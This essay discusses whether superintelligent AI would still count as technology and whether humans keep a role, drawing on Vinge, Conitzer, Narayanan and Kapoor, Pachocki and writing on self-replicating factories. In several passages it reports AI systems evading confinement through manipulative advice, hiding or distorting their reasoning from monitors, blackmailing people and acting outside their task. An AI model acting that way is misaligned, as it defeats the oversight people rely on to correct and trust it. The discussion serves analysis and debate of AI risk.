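# Would superintelligence still look like technology, and would humans keep a place in what follows?

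## What the claim says and where it came from

Superintelligence usually means AI that greatly exceeds people, and in some definitions large human organisations, at nearly every cognitive task. Several writers have argued that a world shaped by such AI would no longer contain technology in the ordinary sense of things that people make, use and understand. This claim often comes with a second one, that people would lose their place in such a world, meaning their work, income, influence or security.

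A power station shows what the claim about technology would change. A company builds it to supply customers with electricity, engineers know why the turbines turn, operators can shut them down, and the building is easy to tell apart from the river beside it. A hypothetical system might instead spread across a landscape, gathering energy, repairing and copying its own parts, and redesigning itself as it goes, with no operator or customers. People may have started it long ago, and it may also contain turbines. Whether it is still technology depends on how we define the word.

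### Four marks of technology

Philosophers don't agree on a definition of technology, but four features from their accounts make a usable test. Someone made the thing for a purpose, it serves a user other than itself, people can understand or inspect how it works, and people can tell it apart from its users and surroundings. The power station has all four features, while the spreading system has at most the first.

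The economist W. Brian Arthur (2007), in *The structure of invention*, defined a technology as "a means to fulfill a human purpose". The purpose can be vague or changing; a computer, he noted, has no single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* gives the standard philosophical definition of an artefact as an object made intentionally, by modifying some material, for a purpose. Wood shavings don't qualify because the carver didn't intend to make them, and a stick thrown for a dog doesn't qualify because nobody altered it. This definition doesn't require the purpose to be human, so a beaver's dam might meet it, and so might a machine that one AI system builds for another. Such a machine would be an artefact but not a technology in Arthur's sense, so some of the disagreement about superintelligence is about whether a technology must serve a human purpose.

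*A user.* The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* describes a common view of engineering in which a client or society supplies the need and the engineer finds a way to meet it. The device's goals come from outside it. A machine can maintain itself and still count as technology. A power station that drives its own cooling pumps, for example, still serves its customers. The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon went further and held that only machines that help sustain the conditions of their own operation are technological objects, which rules out hammers. A system loses this mark of technology when nobody outside it sets its goals.

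*Understanding.* Arthur holds that understanding a technology means understanding its principle and how working parts put that principle into effect. The principle of a clock, for example, is to count the beats of some stable frequency. Understanding comes in degrees. The philosopher Steven Vogel argues that building anything takes "black boxes all the way down", since all builders rely on processes they did not design and do not fully grasp. Most people cannot explain how their own telephones work. This mark can therefore require only that some people know the principle or could find it out with effort. AI already makes even this weaker requirement hard to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers introduced "explainability" as a new standard because AI systems are so opaque.

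*Separateness.* Aristotle distinguished things that have their origin in themselves, such as animals, from things that have their origin in a craftsman. This distinction was open to dispute even then, since Plato thought of the natural world as the work of a divine craftsman, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*. The anthropologist Dan Sperber challenges it with the example of seedless grapes. Without seeds, the fruit seems to have lost its biological function, but its sweetness leads growers to propagate the vine from cuttings, so it serves both the grower and the plant. The boundary between a tool and its user is no firmer. Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease whose notebook of addresses does for him what memory does for other people, and they conclude that the notebook is part of his mind.

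Grapes, notebooks and telephones each fit at least one mark of technology poorly, so losing a single mark cannot be enough to put something outside technology. The claim about superintelligence becomes interesting when several marks are lost at once, or when there is no longer a user, because it is hard to call something a means if it serves nobody's ends.

### What the claim can mean

The claim that superintelligence would leave technology behind can refer to any of three outcomes, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

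The mildest reading is that people would keep using the products and lose only their understanding of how the products work. A patient might take a drug and get better, for example, even though no human chemist could explain how it worked. This reading would be wrong if human engineers could still work out the principles, perhaps with AI systems teaching them, because the products would then be ordinary technology that takes longer to learn. It would be too weak if people kept using the devices but no longer decided what they were for.

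A stronger reading is that the AI would act for itself, and so would not be a tool. Philosophers disagree about what this takes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christian List thinks an AI system could be a genuine agent if that is the best interpretation of its behaviour, while Sven Nyholm sees such systems as tools or collaborators under human direction. Evidence against this reading would be highly capable systems that kept to the goals people gave them and let people change those goals or switch them off.

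The history of technology gives little support to the stronger reading. In *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, Arthur calls technology "self-creating" because every new device combines older ones, but he compares the process to a coral reef, which builds itself only through the activity of small organisms. Human inventors play that part in technology. The stronger reading requires AI to take over from them, which has no precedent.

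On the most radical reading, nobody could distinguish a superintelligence's technology from nature. Evidence against this would be a trace that advanced engineering cannot avoid leaving, such as waste heat in a pattern that no natural process produces. The best-known evidence for it is the absence of any visible alien civilisation, but this is weak support because the absence has more ordinary explanations. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (Corbet, 2025) favours one in which the Galaxy has a modest number of civilisations with unspectacular technology.

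Something that looks natural can also be useful. The science-fiction writer Karl Schroeder has imagined a future he calls the Rewilding. Singularity Weblog's *Karl Schroeder the singularity is an old idea keep moving forward* gives his example of a town that lets the local wetlands clean its water instead of building a treatment plant. A visitor would see a marsh, but the town would still be using it.

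### From Butler to Schroeder

These ideas are older than computers. On 13 June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler signed "Cellarius". Butler had recently read *On the Origin of Species*, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early thinking about self-reproducing machines. His letter treated the lever, the wedge and the pulley as the earliest forms of "mechanical life" and asked what their descendants meant for the human race. He expected machines to overtake people but still treat them well, because machines would need humans to feed, repair and reproduce them. His reassurance depends entirely on that need, which a system that repairs and copies itself would not have.

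In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the scientist J. D. Bernal predicted a change in the users of technology rather than in their tools. He thought that settling space and mechanising the body would go together, since a mechanised human could live where an organic one could not. The result would be "virtually a new species or several new species", and he gave this, or something like it, about an even chance. The machinery in Bernal's future would still have a user, but with no clear boundary between the two. A newspaper notice from December of that year, *The Man of the Future*, said that science would eventually abolish man's separate individuality.

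The mathematician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". People who quote Good often drop his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. If it is, people stop inventing and the machine remains their tool.

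Arthur C. Clarke wrote, "Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic." According to the University of Warwick's *Clarke's Third Law*, the sentence appears in the 1973 revision of his essay collection *Profiles of the Future*. It concerns only whether onlookers understand the technology. People could still control technology they don't understand, as the passenger on a flying carpet chooses where it goes.

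Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, combined these ideas in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He quoted Good with approval but objected that the machine Good described would not be humankind's tool. Vinge considered the arrival of superhuman minds the essence of the singularity. Without them, he wrote, there would only be a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed.

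Schroeder came last, around 2011, and replaced "magic" in Clarke's law with "Nature". The Technium's *Undetectable Technology* reproduces his reasoning. He argued that waste is a sign of poor engineering, so machines give off less of it as they improve. In his account, they eventually approach thermodynamic equilibrium with their environment, and an ecology without waste replaces the economy. He offered this conjecture to explain why astronomers see no aliens, but he did not claim to have shown that any civilisation reaches this state.

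### AGI, superintelligence and AI in late 2026

Good's definition compared the machine with a single clever person, but current definitions are more demanding. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as a system that performs at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Artificial superintelligence* (ASI) has to outperform large groups of experts in virtually every field. For example, an ASI would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because a group with newer technology might win by building an ASI first and giving it the problem.

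They also considered a stricter definition, under which a system is superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it makes practically no difference to its performance. They set it aside partly because it could wrongly suggest that people would no longer be needed. Even if people had nothing to add to the system's thinking, they argue, people would still have to use it to produce things that people find worthwhile. This argument holds for a system with human users, but the stronger reading of the claim denies that the system would have any.

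An *intelligence explosion* now means a rapid rise in AI ability driven by AI systems doing AI research. If each advance speeds up the next, the rate of growth rises with ability. In theory, such growth reaches infinity in a finite time. Real systems reach limits first, and the curve flattens into an S shape, but Genewein and colleagues say that nobody knows where the flattening would begin for AI research. *Macrostrategy*, the study of which present choices most affect the very long-run future, is urgent largely because of that uncertainty, since a fast enough explosion would leave little time to choose once it had begun.

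By December 2026, AI systems had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with an outside force, can blow up in finite time. They had also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. They were superhuman at many tasks but not all, so they fell short of ASI as Genewein and colleagues define it.

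### Two claims, four combinations

Whether the outcome would still be technology and whether people would keep a place in it are separate questions. Any combination of answers is consistent, and Vinge's essay alone contains an example of nearly every one.

AI could remain a technology like others, and people could keep their place. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that AI is a "normal technology", to be understood and governed like other powerful general-purpose technologies. Genewein and colleagues take seriously the possibility that its effects will be no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone, and will come slowly enough for societies to adapt. Vinge also considered a version of this, and thought that if computers grew very powerful but nothing ever "woke up", people would probably look on the period as a golden age.

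Machines could also remain technology, each with a purpose, an owner and an off switch, while most people lost their place. Vinge reports a remark by Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist, that governments with such powerful tools might decide they no longer needed citizens.

The machines could also stop being tools and people could still do well. Vinge asked readers to imagine a being with a thousand times their abilities that grants every safe wish and still has 99.9 per cent of its time free. People would live among "benevolent gods" in a universe they never really understood. He called this a wonderful dream but did not expect it, because he thought rules strict enough to make such a being safe would also make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that human competition would favour the rivals.

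The last combination, in which the machines serve no human user and people have no place, is the one people usually fear. *The Coming Technological Singularity* lists human extinction as one form of it and suggests there may be worse, such as minds of roughly human ability working as components of larger minds, with some of these components doing only signal processing.

Proof that superintelligence could never be a tool would not show that people must lose their income or influence. A guarantee of perfect obedience would also do little for most people until they knew whom the machines obeyed. Whether superintelligence is a tool may still affect whether humans keep a place in practice, because a system with human users has at least one lasting reason to keep some humans around that a system without users lacks.

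## Would a superintelligence still be a tool?

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge wrote that Good's ultraintelligent machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Rabbits sometimes gain from what people do, as when a gardener plants lettuces, but no rabbit gives the gardener instructions. Then again, no rabbit built the gardener. People would build a superintelligence and might be able to shape what it wants, so the comparison needs an argument behind it. Vinge and later writers supply the parts of one:

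1. A tool serves ends that its user sets.
2. People can get the full benefit of a system far more capable than themselves only by giving it wide discretion.
3. A system with wide discretion ends up choosing its ends as well as its means.
4. So a superintelligence that gave people its full benefit would not be their tool.

The first premise defines a tool reasonably, but a superintelligence could be too independent to count as one and still work towards ends that people set, as a builder does for a client. The conclusion is alarming only if the system stops taking its ends from people, and that depends on the premises about discretion.

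### How much discretion would it need?

Vinge expected competition to favour machines with fewer rules, and he also doubted that anyone could confine a superior mind. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with a thin data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Given some years of their own time, the prisoner would surely think of "helpful advice" that would also set them free. Vinge called a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman". He thought a "strongly" superhuman mind would differ in more than speed, since a dog's mind might gain no human insight from running at high speed for a thousand years. His argument about confinement assumes that the mind wants to escape, which may not be true of a superintelligence.

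In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer supposes that the AI does whatever people want and asks whether they could tell it anything sensible. A superintelligence would have options that no human could think of, so no human can give an example of one. Conitzer instead imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with their interests, and he writes seven short "memoirs" by the humans who serve them.

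In four of the memoirs, the humans have little discretion and the ants die in large numbers. In the first, the humans build bridges and spear anteaters but never study anything, so they don't know what to do when a fungal disease arrives. In the second, they have identified the fungus in their spare time but may act only as they did before. In the third, they may only pass on information, and ants can learn where food is but not what an infection is. In the fourth, they may act on their theories, but only in ways an ant would recognise, so they lead sick ants away from the nest and never develop an antifungal.

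In the other memoirs, humans have more freedom. In one, humans who get satisfaction from killing anteaters start anteater farms and release the animals beside the colonies. In another, the ant hill is sacred but humans may change everything else, and they fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect the ants, who stay on Earth without knowing what a planet is. In the last, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what ants would want if they understood physics, and arranges for some of them to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question means anything, because an ant that understood physics would be a different creature. The Council would mostly be acting on its own view of what is good for ants.

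Conitzer makes a good case that tight limits waste a superior helper's ability, but a weaker one that discretion over means turns into discretion over ends. The humans who guard the sacred ant hill choose nearly all the means and never replace the end. The ants lose opportunities under this arrangement, though Conitzer allows that some people might settle for that. Discretion over means becomes discretion over ends when an instruction is too vague to determine what to do in the cases that come up, and a system with more options will meet more such cases. "Keep us healthy" is vague in this way, but "Prove this theorem" is not, because a computer can check a formal proof no matter how the system found it.

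The argument also depends on the size of the gap between human and AI understanding. Conitzer suspects that many researchers who work on alignment, meaning getting AI to act as people intend, have weaker systems in mind, such as an AI that understands every subject about as well as a gifted person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could still usefully take part in that system's decisions. He doubts the gap would stay so small and points out that, after a century, physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics. But engineers without that grasp have built transistors and lasers for their own purposes, so people can evidently direct some things they only partly understand.

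### Grown more than designed

Conitzer's humans obey their ants perfectly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says developers can't count on such obedience from real AI systems. In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), he describes AI as "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times, then have to study the resulting system much as neuroscientists study a brain. They find small mechanisms inside it but cannot fully describe how the whole thing works.

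This weakens the mark of understanding. It also slightly weakens the mark of purpose, since the developers chose the training procedure but not everything it produced. A system can still have users who didn't design it and don't understand it. Bakers have used yeast for thousands of years without designing it, and for most of that time they didn't know what it was.

Pachocki's distinction between two kinds of alignment bears more directly on whether AI is a tool. *Goal alignment* means the AI tries to accomplish the goal it has been given. *Value alignment* means it holds general principles and acts reasonably on them when its objectives are unclear or in conflict, or when the situation is unfamiliar. A tool needs only goal alignment. Pachocki thinks value alignment matters more in the long run, which makes sense if capable systems keep facing situations their instructions don't cover.

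He thinks neither of the two main training methods for alignment is reliable enough. One rewards behaviour that fits a written specification, and it can fail in situations the training did not cover. For example, in a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents refrained from manipulating people but did other things outside their task. The other draws on the well-behaved parts of what a model learned from its training text. Further training on very hard objectives can undo this, because the model may learn to distort its good-sounding reasoning to reach the goal.

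OpenAI has mainly checked its models by reading their written reasoning, which it tries not to train directly so that the models have no incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki reports that this check is becoming less reliable because the reasoning increasingly mixes with messages and tool use that the company has to supervise, and because the models are getting better at manipulating their reasoning and at doing without it. In a passage about agents that somebody has trained to do harm, he expects some agents to pursue their own objectives and to bargain with people, trick them or blackmail them. He wants developers to slow down until they meet shared safety standards, which suggests he doesn't think the loss of control is inevitable.

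### The case for normal technology

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor deny that people need to give it this much discretion. They mean the title of *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, as a description of present AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. "Normal" means that people and institutions decide what becomes of the technology, which has no will of its own. A normal technology can still be as important as electricity or the internet, and its effects can be hard to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor note in a later piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), that the harms of flattering chatbots took most observers by surprise. They add that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title.

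Narayanan and Kapoor first argue that AI will spread slowly. Inventing a method, building products with it, getting individuals to use them and reorganising institutions around them are separate stages, and each can happen only so fast. Electric dynamos did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners saw large gains only after redesigning their buildings around the production line and changing how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades as well.

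They also see limits on how fast AI can learn to do consequential things. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took more than two decades because developers could not safely put many cars on the road until earlier versions had proved reliable. Another limit is that organisations leave much of what they know unwritten. New knowledge about drugs or economic policy requires experiments on people, which societies restrict for good reasons. More research may not help much either, since a study of over a billion citations found that it is harder for new ideas to gain attention in fields that publish more papers.

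Narayanan and Kapoor then question the idea of superintelligence itself. They think the important quantity is power, the ability to change one's environment, which people have gained through tools while their brains have stayed much the same. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. Chess is an exception, because speed matters so much that a human partner can do little except defer to the machine, but they expect few real tasks to resemble it. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, AI will never outperform people working with AI by enough to make giving it wide discretion necessary.

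Narayanan and Kapoor think control is mainly a job for engineers and institutions. Requiring a person to approve every action turns approval into a formality, but operators have many options between that and simply trusting the AI. They can audit it, monitor it, restrict its access to what each task requires, make its actions reversible and install circuit breakers that halt it. In a nuclear reactor, for example, narrow automatic systems handle whatever is too fast for humans, but humans still control the plant. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of specifying tasks and overseeing AI, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be profitable. If a company's robot stole paper clips when asked to fetch them quickly, the company would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important.

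The Knight First Amendment Institute essay makes two admissions that limit this case. It says that people will always be tempted to let AI carry out larger tasks from end to end, and it relies on the resulting risks to hold them back. It also excludes military AI, where competition may be hardest to resist. The essay does not claim to know what comes after the world it describes, and compares its position to that of someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution who could usefully have thought about factories but not about computers. Its case therefore gives little guidance about the most distant forms of superintelligence.

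### Six objections from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to improve itself until such limits no longer hold. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses.

Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that AI would spread slowly, pointing to cautious institutions, including hospitals where a tool for predicting sepsis missed two thirds of cases. The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. These figures include anyone who uses AI, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor stress intensity of use and cite an estimate that generative AI assisted with only 0.5 to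 3.5 per cent of American work hours in 2024, so both sets of figures can be right. The AI Futures Project's better point is that its forecast depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, and AI companies face few of the obstacles that hospitals do.

Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, while self-driving cars have taken many years to develop. The group attributes this difference to AI's inefficient use of data, which could improve. The comparison is a little unfair, because teenagers have years of experience seeing and moving before their first lesson. The group agrees that self-improvement would be gradual, but says it could still be dangerously fast, just as the face of Mount Everest is gradual but too steep to ski down safely.

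*The meaning of superintelligence.* The group says one intelligence can exceed another even if intelligence has no single measure, just as a jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person although size has no single measure. It sees no reason why the limit of forecasting or persuasion should lie exactly at the human level. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they never placed a biological limit on human ability. In their view, people become better forecasters as their tools improve, and AI is one of those tools.

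*Control without alignment.* The AI Futures Project accepts that ordinary controls can work while AI is close to human level. It compares using them against a far more capable AI to using a secure web connection to keep out the Israeli intelligence service. Spy agencies need good computer security, but they also need to know whether their own agents are loyal. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI as an engineering problem and note that defenders can inspect the system's internals. Pachocki says monitoring is getting weaker, which counts against their confidence, although he is hopeful that researchers can improve it.

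Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because further research might show that the risk is zero. They contrast it with nuclear war, where the uncertainty is about how events will unfold. The group points out that skilled forecasters have disagreed by a factor of ten about the yearly risk of death from nuclear war, and that in early 2020 many people dismissed a coronavirus pandemic as too speculative to prepare for.

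Even if the danger were many decades away, the group would begin preparing now. It cites antibiotic resistance as a problem that earlier generations could have eased. The group nevertheless calls Narayanan and Kapoor about 75 per cent allies, since both sides want more transparency from AI companies, protection for whistleblowers and reporting of incidents.

### AI as a social technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue that debates about superintelligence start from a category error, which is to see large AI models as self-motivated agents in the making. They think the models are more like libraries, languages, markets and bureaucracies. They define a social technology as a systematic means of reorganising relationships among people. A language model connects its users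 to the many people who wrote the text it learned from, although the users seem to be dealing only with a machine. Farrell and Shalizi date the real Singularity to the Industrial Revolution and expect AI to be another messy stage of it.

This view challenges the premise that a tool serves ends its user sets. Markets and bureaucracies are human creations that serve purposes, but no single user sets their ends, and people can lose control of them even though neither has a will of its own. A society could lose control of AI in the same way. The charge of category error applies better to models that predict text than to the agents that worry Pachocki, which are trained to reach difficult objectives.

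### The 2026 restatement

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position in November 2026 with Rishi Bommasani, when the three announced a research organisation called STABL. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. Many AI executives, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Others want to protect existing institutions from AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan place themselves among the few who take both AI's potential and the bottlenecks seriously.

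Kapoor and colleagues use medicine to show the difference. Some people predict that superintelligence will quickly cure nearly every disease, and others reply that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the reply and ask how to make drug testing faster.

Kapoor and colleagues concede a good deal in the restatement. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the work of improving AI, because they thought AI research was nowhere close to it. Kapoor and colleagues now take it seriously enough to make measuring it a research priority. They also write that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change", whereas the 2025 essay held that people could keep control of AI without drastic policy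 interventions.

They still hold their central claim that human and organisational change will set the pace. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the AI agents' papers. Pachocki, by contrast, writes that OpenAI's internal results lead him to strongly expect that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement.

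### Facts and words

Part of this dispute is about vocabulary. Suppose an AI is instructed to keep people healthy and runs a country's hospitals well for thirty years, but no doctor can understand its decisions. Vinge could say it had stopped being a tool, Narayanan and Kapoor could call it a badly governed technology, and Farrell and Shalizi could call it a new kind of bureaucracy, even if they all agreed on every fact about the hospitals. The word "intelligence" causes similar trouble, because Narayanan and Kapoor credit people with what they can do using AI, while the AI Futures Project compares AI directly with people.

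The choice of words can still affect policy. After President Trump proposed renaming AI "super intelligence", Amber Sinha argued in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026) that such terms distort people's understanding of computer systems and misdirect public concern. The word "tool" can also mislead if it suggests that somebody must be in control.

Other disagreements are about facts, and evidence could change minds on them. One is whether people working with AI will keep outperforming AI alone at important tasks. If adding people stops helping, Narayanan and Kapoor's account of human power becomes much weaker. Another is whether self-improving AI could remove bottlenecks outside the laboratory, and the answer depends partly on what growth models imply about factories and energy. Two more are whether monitoring can catch a capable system that is trying to deceive its operators, and whether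 competitors who give AI more discretion win. Conitzer's question of whether there are important choices humans will never be able to understand is also factual, but it may be the hardest to settle, because people might not recognise such a choice if they met one. Whether people should give AI authority over such choices is a separate dispute about values.

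## What physics allows and how fast it could be built

An AI that designs a better power station still has to get it built. How much a superintelligence could change the material world depends on what physics allows and how quickly people or machines could build what it designs.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *technological maturity* for having nearly all the capabilities that physics permits. The definition doesn't specify when, or whether, anyone will reach that point. Writers who describe life near it usually start from self-copying factories, atomically precise manufacturing, and sunlight collection on a scale far beyond present industry.

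### Factories that build factories

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked what a machine would need in order to build a copy of itself. It would need a complete plan, but a complete plan seems to have to contain a plan of itself, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this regress by using the plan twice. One part of the machine follows it as instructions to build a new body, and another part copies it into the new machine without interpreting it. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it before they divide.

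Von Neumann's proof concerned an abstract grid on which parts don't have to be manufactured. A real factory has to make bearings, lubricants and computer chips. Engineers use the term *closure* for the share of its own parts that a factory can produce. In 1980 a NASA summer study designed a lunar factory around a seed of about 100 tonnes, which would dig up soil, run on sunlight and copy itself in about a year. The designers expected Earth to keep supplying some parts, mainly electronics. In the long run such a factory can grow no faster than the supply of the parts it can't make, so one that produces 95 per cent of itself still depends on the industry that produces the rest.

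Physical systems can copy themselves, as living cells do. A bacterium turns sugar, salts and gases into a second bacterium, and the species *Vibrio natriegens* can do this in under ten minutes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses it as one example of fast replication.

Cells are weaker evidence about factories than this suggests. They multiply quickly partly because they are small, and elephants take a decade or so to reach breeding age. Their chemistry works in water at mild temperatures and yields wood, shell and silk, but no steel or microchips. Natural cells also don't have to make goods for others, as a factory does. Bacteria engineered to make insulin tend to grow more slowly, and mutants that have stopped making it can take over the tank. Cells also don't show that people would understand a machine of this kind. In 2016 a team at the J. Craig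 Venter Institute built a bacterium with only 473 genes and did not know what 149 of them did.

### Drexler and Smalley

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", molecular machines that would build a very wide range of structures by holding reactive molecules in position and bonding them one after another, much as cells use enzymes to build molecules. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) sketched a desktop factory weighing about a kilogram that would make roughly its own weight in products every hour. Such a factory could make diamond-like materials far stronger than steel for their weight, and it could also build more factories.

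In 2001 the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley objected that assemblers would have "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". A chemical reaction involves perhaps a dozen atoms in a tiny space, and an assembler would need about as many manipulators to control them all. Because the manipulators would also be made of atoms, they would be too thick to fit. The atoms would also bond to the manipulators, which then couldn't release them.

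Drexler replied that he had never proposed a finger for each atom. An assembler would hold one end of a molecule and press the other against the workpiece, and the molecule's own structure would keep the atoms between them in line. He gave the example of ribosomes, which build a cell's proteins to instructions without fingers. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley objected that ribosomes work in water, and that chemistry in water can't make most of what industry uses. He also doubted that pushing two molecules together outside water would reliably produce the intended reaction. Drexler thought that precise positioning would be enough.

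Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, but Smalley's question about chemistry is still mostly unanswered. In 1999 two researchers used a microscope tip to bond a single carbon monoxide molecule to an iron atom, and in 2003 another group pulled one silicon atom out of a surface and put one back by mechanical force. These operations handled one atom or molecule at a time, and a gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. A US National Research Council committee concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates or speed of such manufacturing.

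Drexler himself later argued that these factories would not need to move around or copy themselves freely, because a desktop box with a power supply and a cartridge of chemicals would be enough. Since someone would own the box and could switch it off, atomically precise manufacturing could transform industry and still be technology in the ordinary sense.

### Sunlight and the cost of computing

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human energy production equals about 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. They calculate that people could raise it a hundredfold by capturing the light that falls on less than 2 per cent of the oceans or deserts. That estimate is optimistic, because panels that turned a fifth of the light into electricity would have to cover about five times that area. They also calculate that the panels would need some 20 billion tonnes of copper, about three times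 what geologists think all deposits contain, and suggest extracting the rest from ordinary rock or finding substitutes.

Heat is another constraint. Panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the planet anyway, but fusion plants, or power beamed down from space, would add new heat. At a hundred times today's energy use, this added heat would average nearly four watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, about the same as the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Industry in space could avoid the problem. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an old civilisation might surround its star with collectors, and astronomers have since looked for them.

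Computing has a minimum energy cost as well. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release heat of at least *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to

E = (1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

One watt could therefore power about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures a second. An AI chip that draws 700 watts and performs 10¹⁵ operations a second uses 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, more than 200 million times Landauer's limit for erasing one bit. Each operation erases many bits, so this ratio overstates the possible improvement, but a large improvement is still possible. The limit is lower at lower temperatures, and a computation that erased nothing could in principle use arbitrarily little energy if it ran slowly enough. Computers could therefore produce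 much less waste heat than they do now, though any that erase information will always produce some.

### Forty doublings

If a system copies itself in a fixed time T, and every copy does the same, a starting mass M₀ grows to

M(t) = M₀ · 2^(t/T).

Forty doublings multiply the mass by about 1.1 trillion, which takes 40 years at one doubling a year or 40 months at one a month. The size of the seed hardly matters, since one ten times as heavy saves only three or four doublings. After 34 doublings, NASA's 100-tonne factory would outweigh everything people had built by 2020, which researchers put at about 1.1 trillion tonnes.

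MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate doubling times from present-day industry. New power plants and high-tech factories take one to three years to build, although Tesla's car factory in Shanghai took ten months. If automated factories could double their number in two years by all working on it, but a quarter of them make other goods instead, their number would grow by a factor of 1.75 every two years and double about every two and a half.

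Robots could multiply faster. A $100,000 robot that works almost round the clock might do $250,000 worth of work a year and cost $25,000 to run, so it would earn the price of a second robot in less than six months. The $250,000 figure is based on present human wages, which might not last once robots were plentiful.

| What doubles | Doubling time | Time for a trillionfold increase |
|---|---|---|
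| Automated factories, with three quarters building more factories | 2.5 years | 100 years |
| NASA's lunar factory | 1 year | 40 years |
| Robots that earn the price of new robots | 6 months | 20 years |
| Fruit flies in ideal conditions | 1 week | 40 weeks |
| Duckweed, a floating plant | 2 days | 80 days |
| *Vibrio natriegens* | 10 minutes | Under 7 hours |

The last column is arithmetic, not a forecast. A bacterium that kept doubling every ten minutes would outweigh the Earth within a day, but real bacteria run out of food long before that. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the living examples only to suggest how fast industry might grow at its peak. They point out that predators, disease and scarce food, which limit fly populations, would not slow an industry run by AI. Such an industry would still have to wait for permits, ore and any component it couldn't make itself.

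### When growth speeds itself up

A population that copies itself at a constant rate grows exponentially. An intelligence explosion in the strict sense also needs each advance to speed up the next, and a simple equation shows when that happens:

dA/dt = c · A^(1+ε)

Here A is the ability of AI systems, c is a positive constant, and ε describes how ability affects its own growth. Dividing both sides by A gives a proportional growth rate of c · A^ε. If ε is zero, that rate is constant and every doubling takes equally long. If ε is negative, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If ε is positive, each takes less time, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, which ends at

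t* = 1 / (ε · c · A₀^ε),

where A₀ is the ability at the start.

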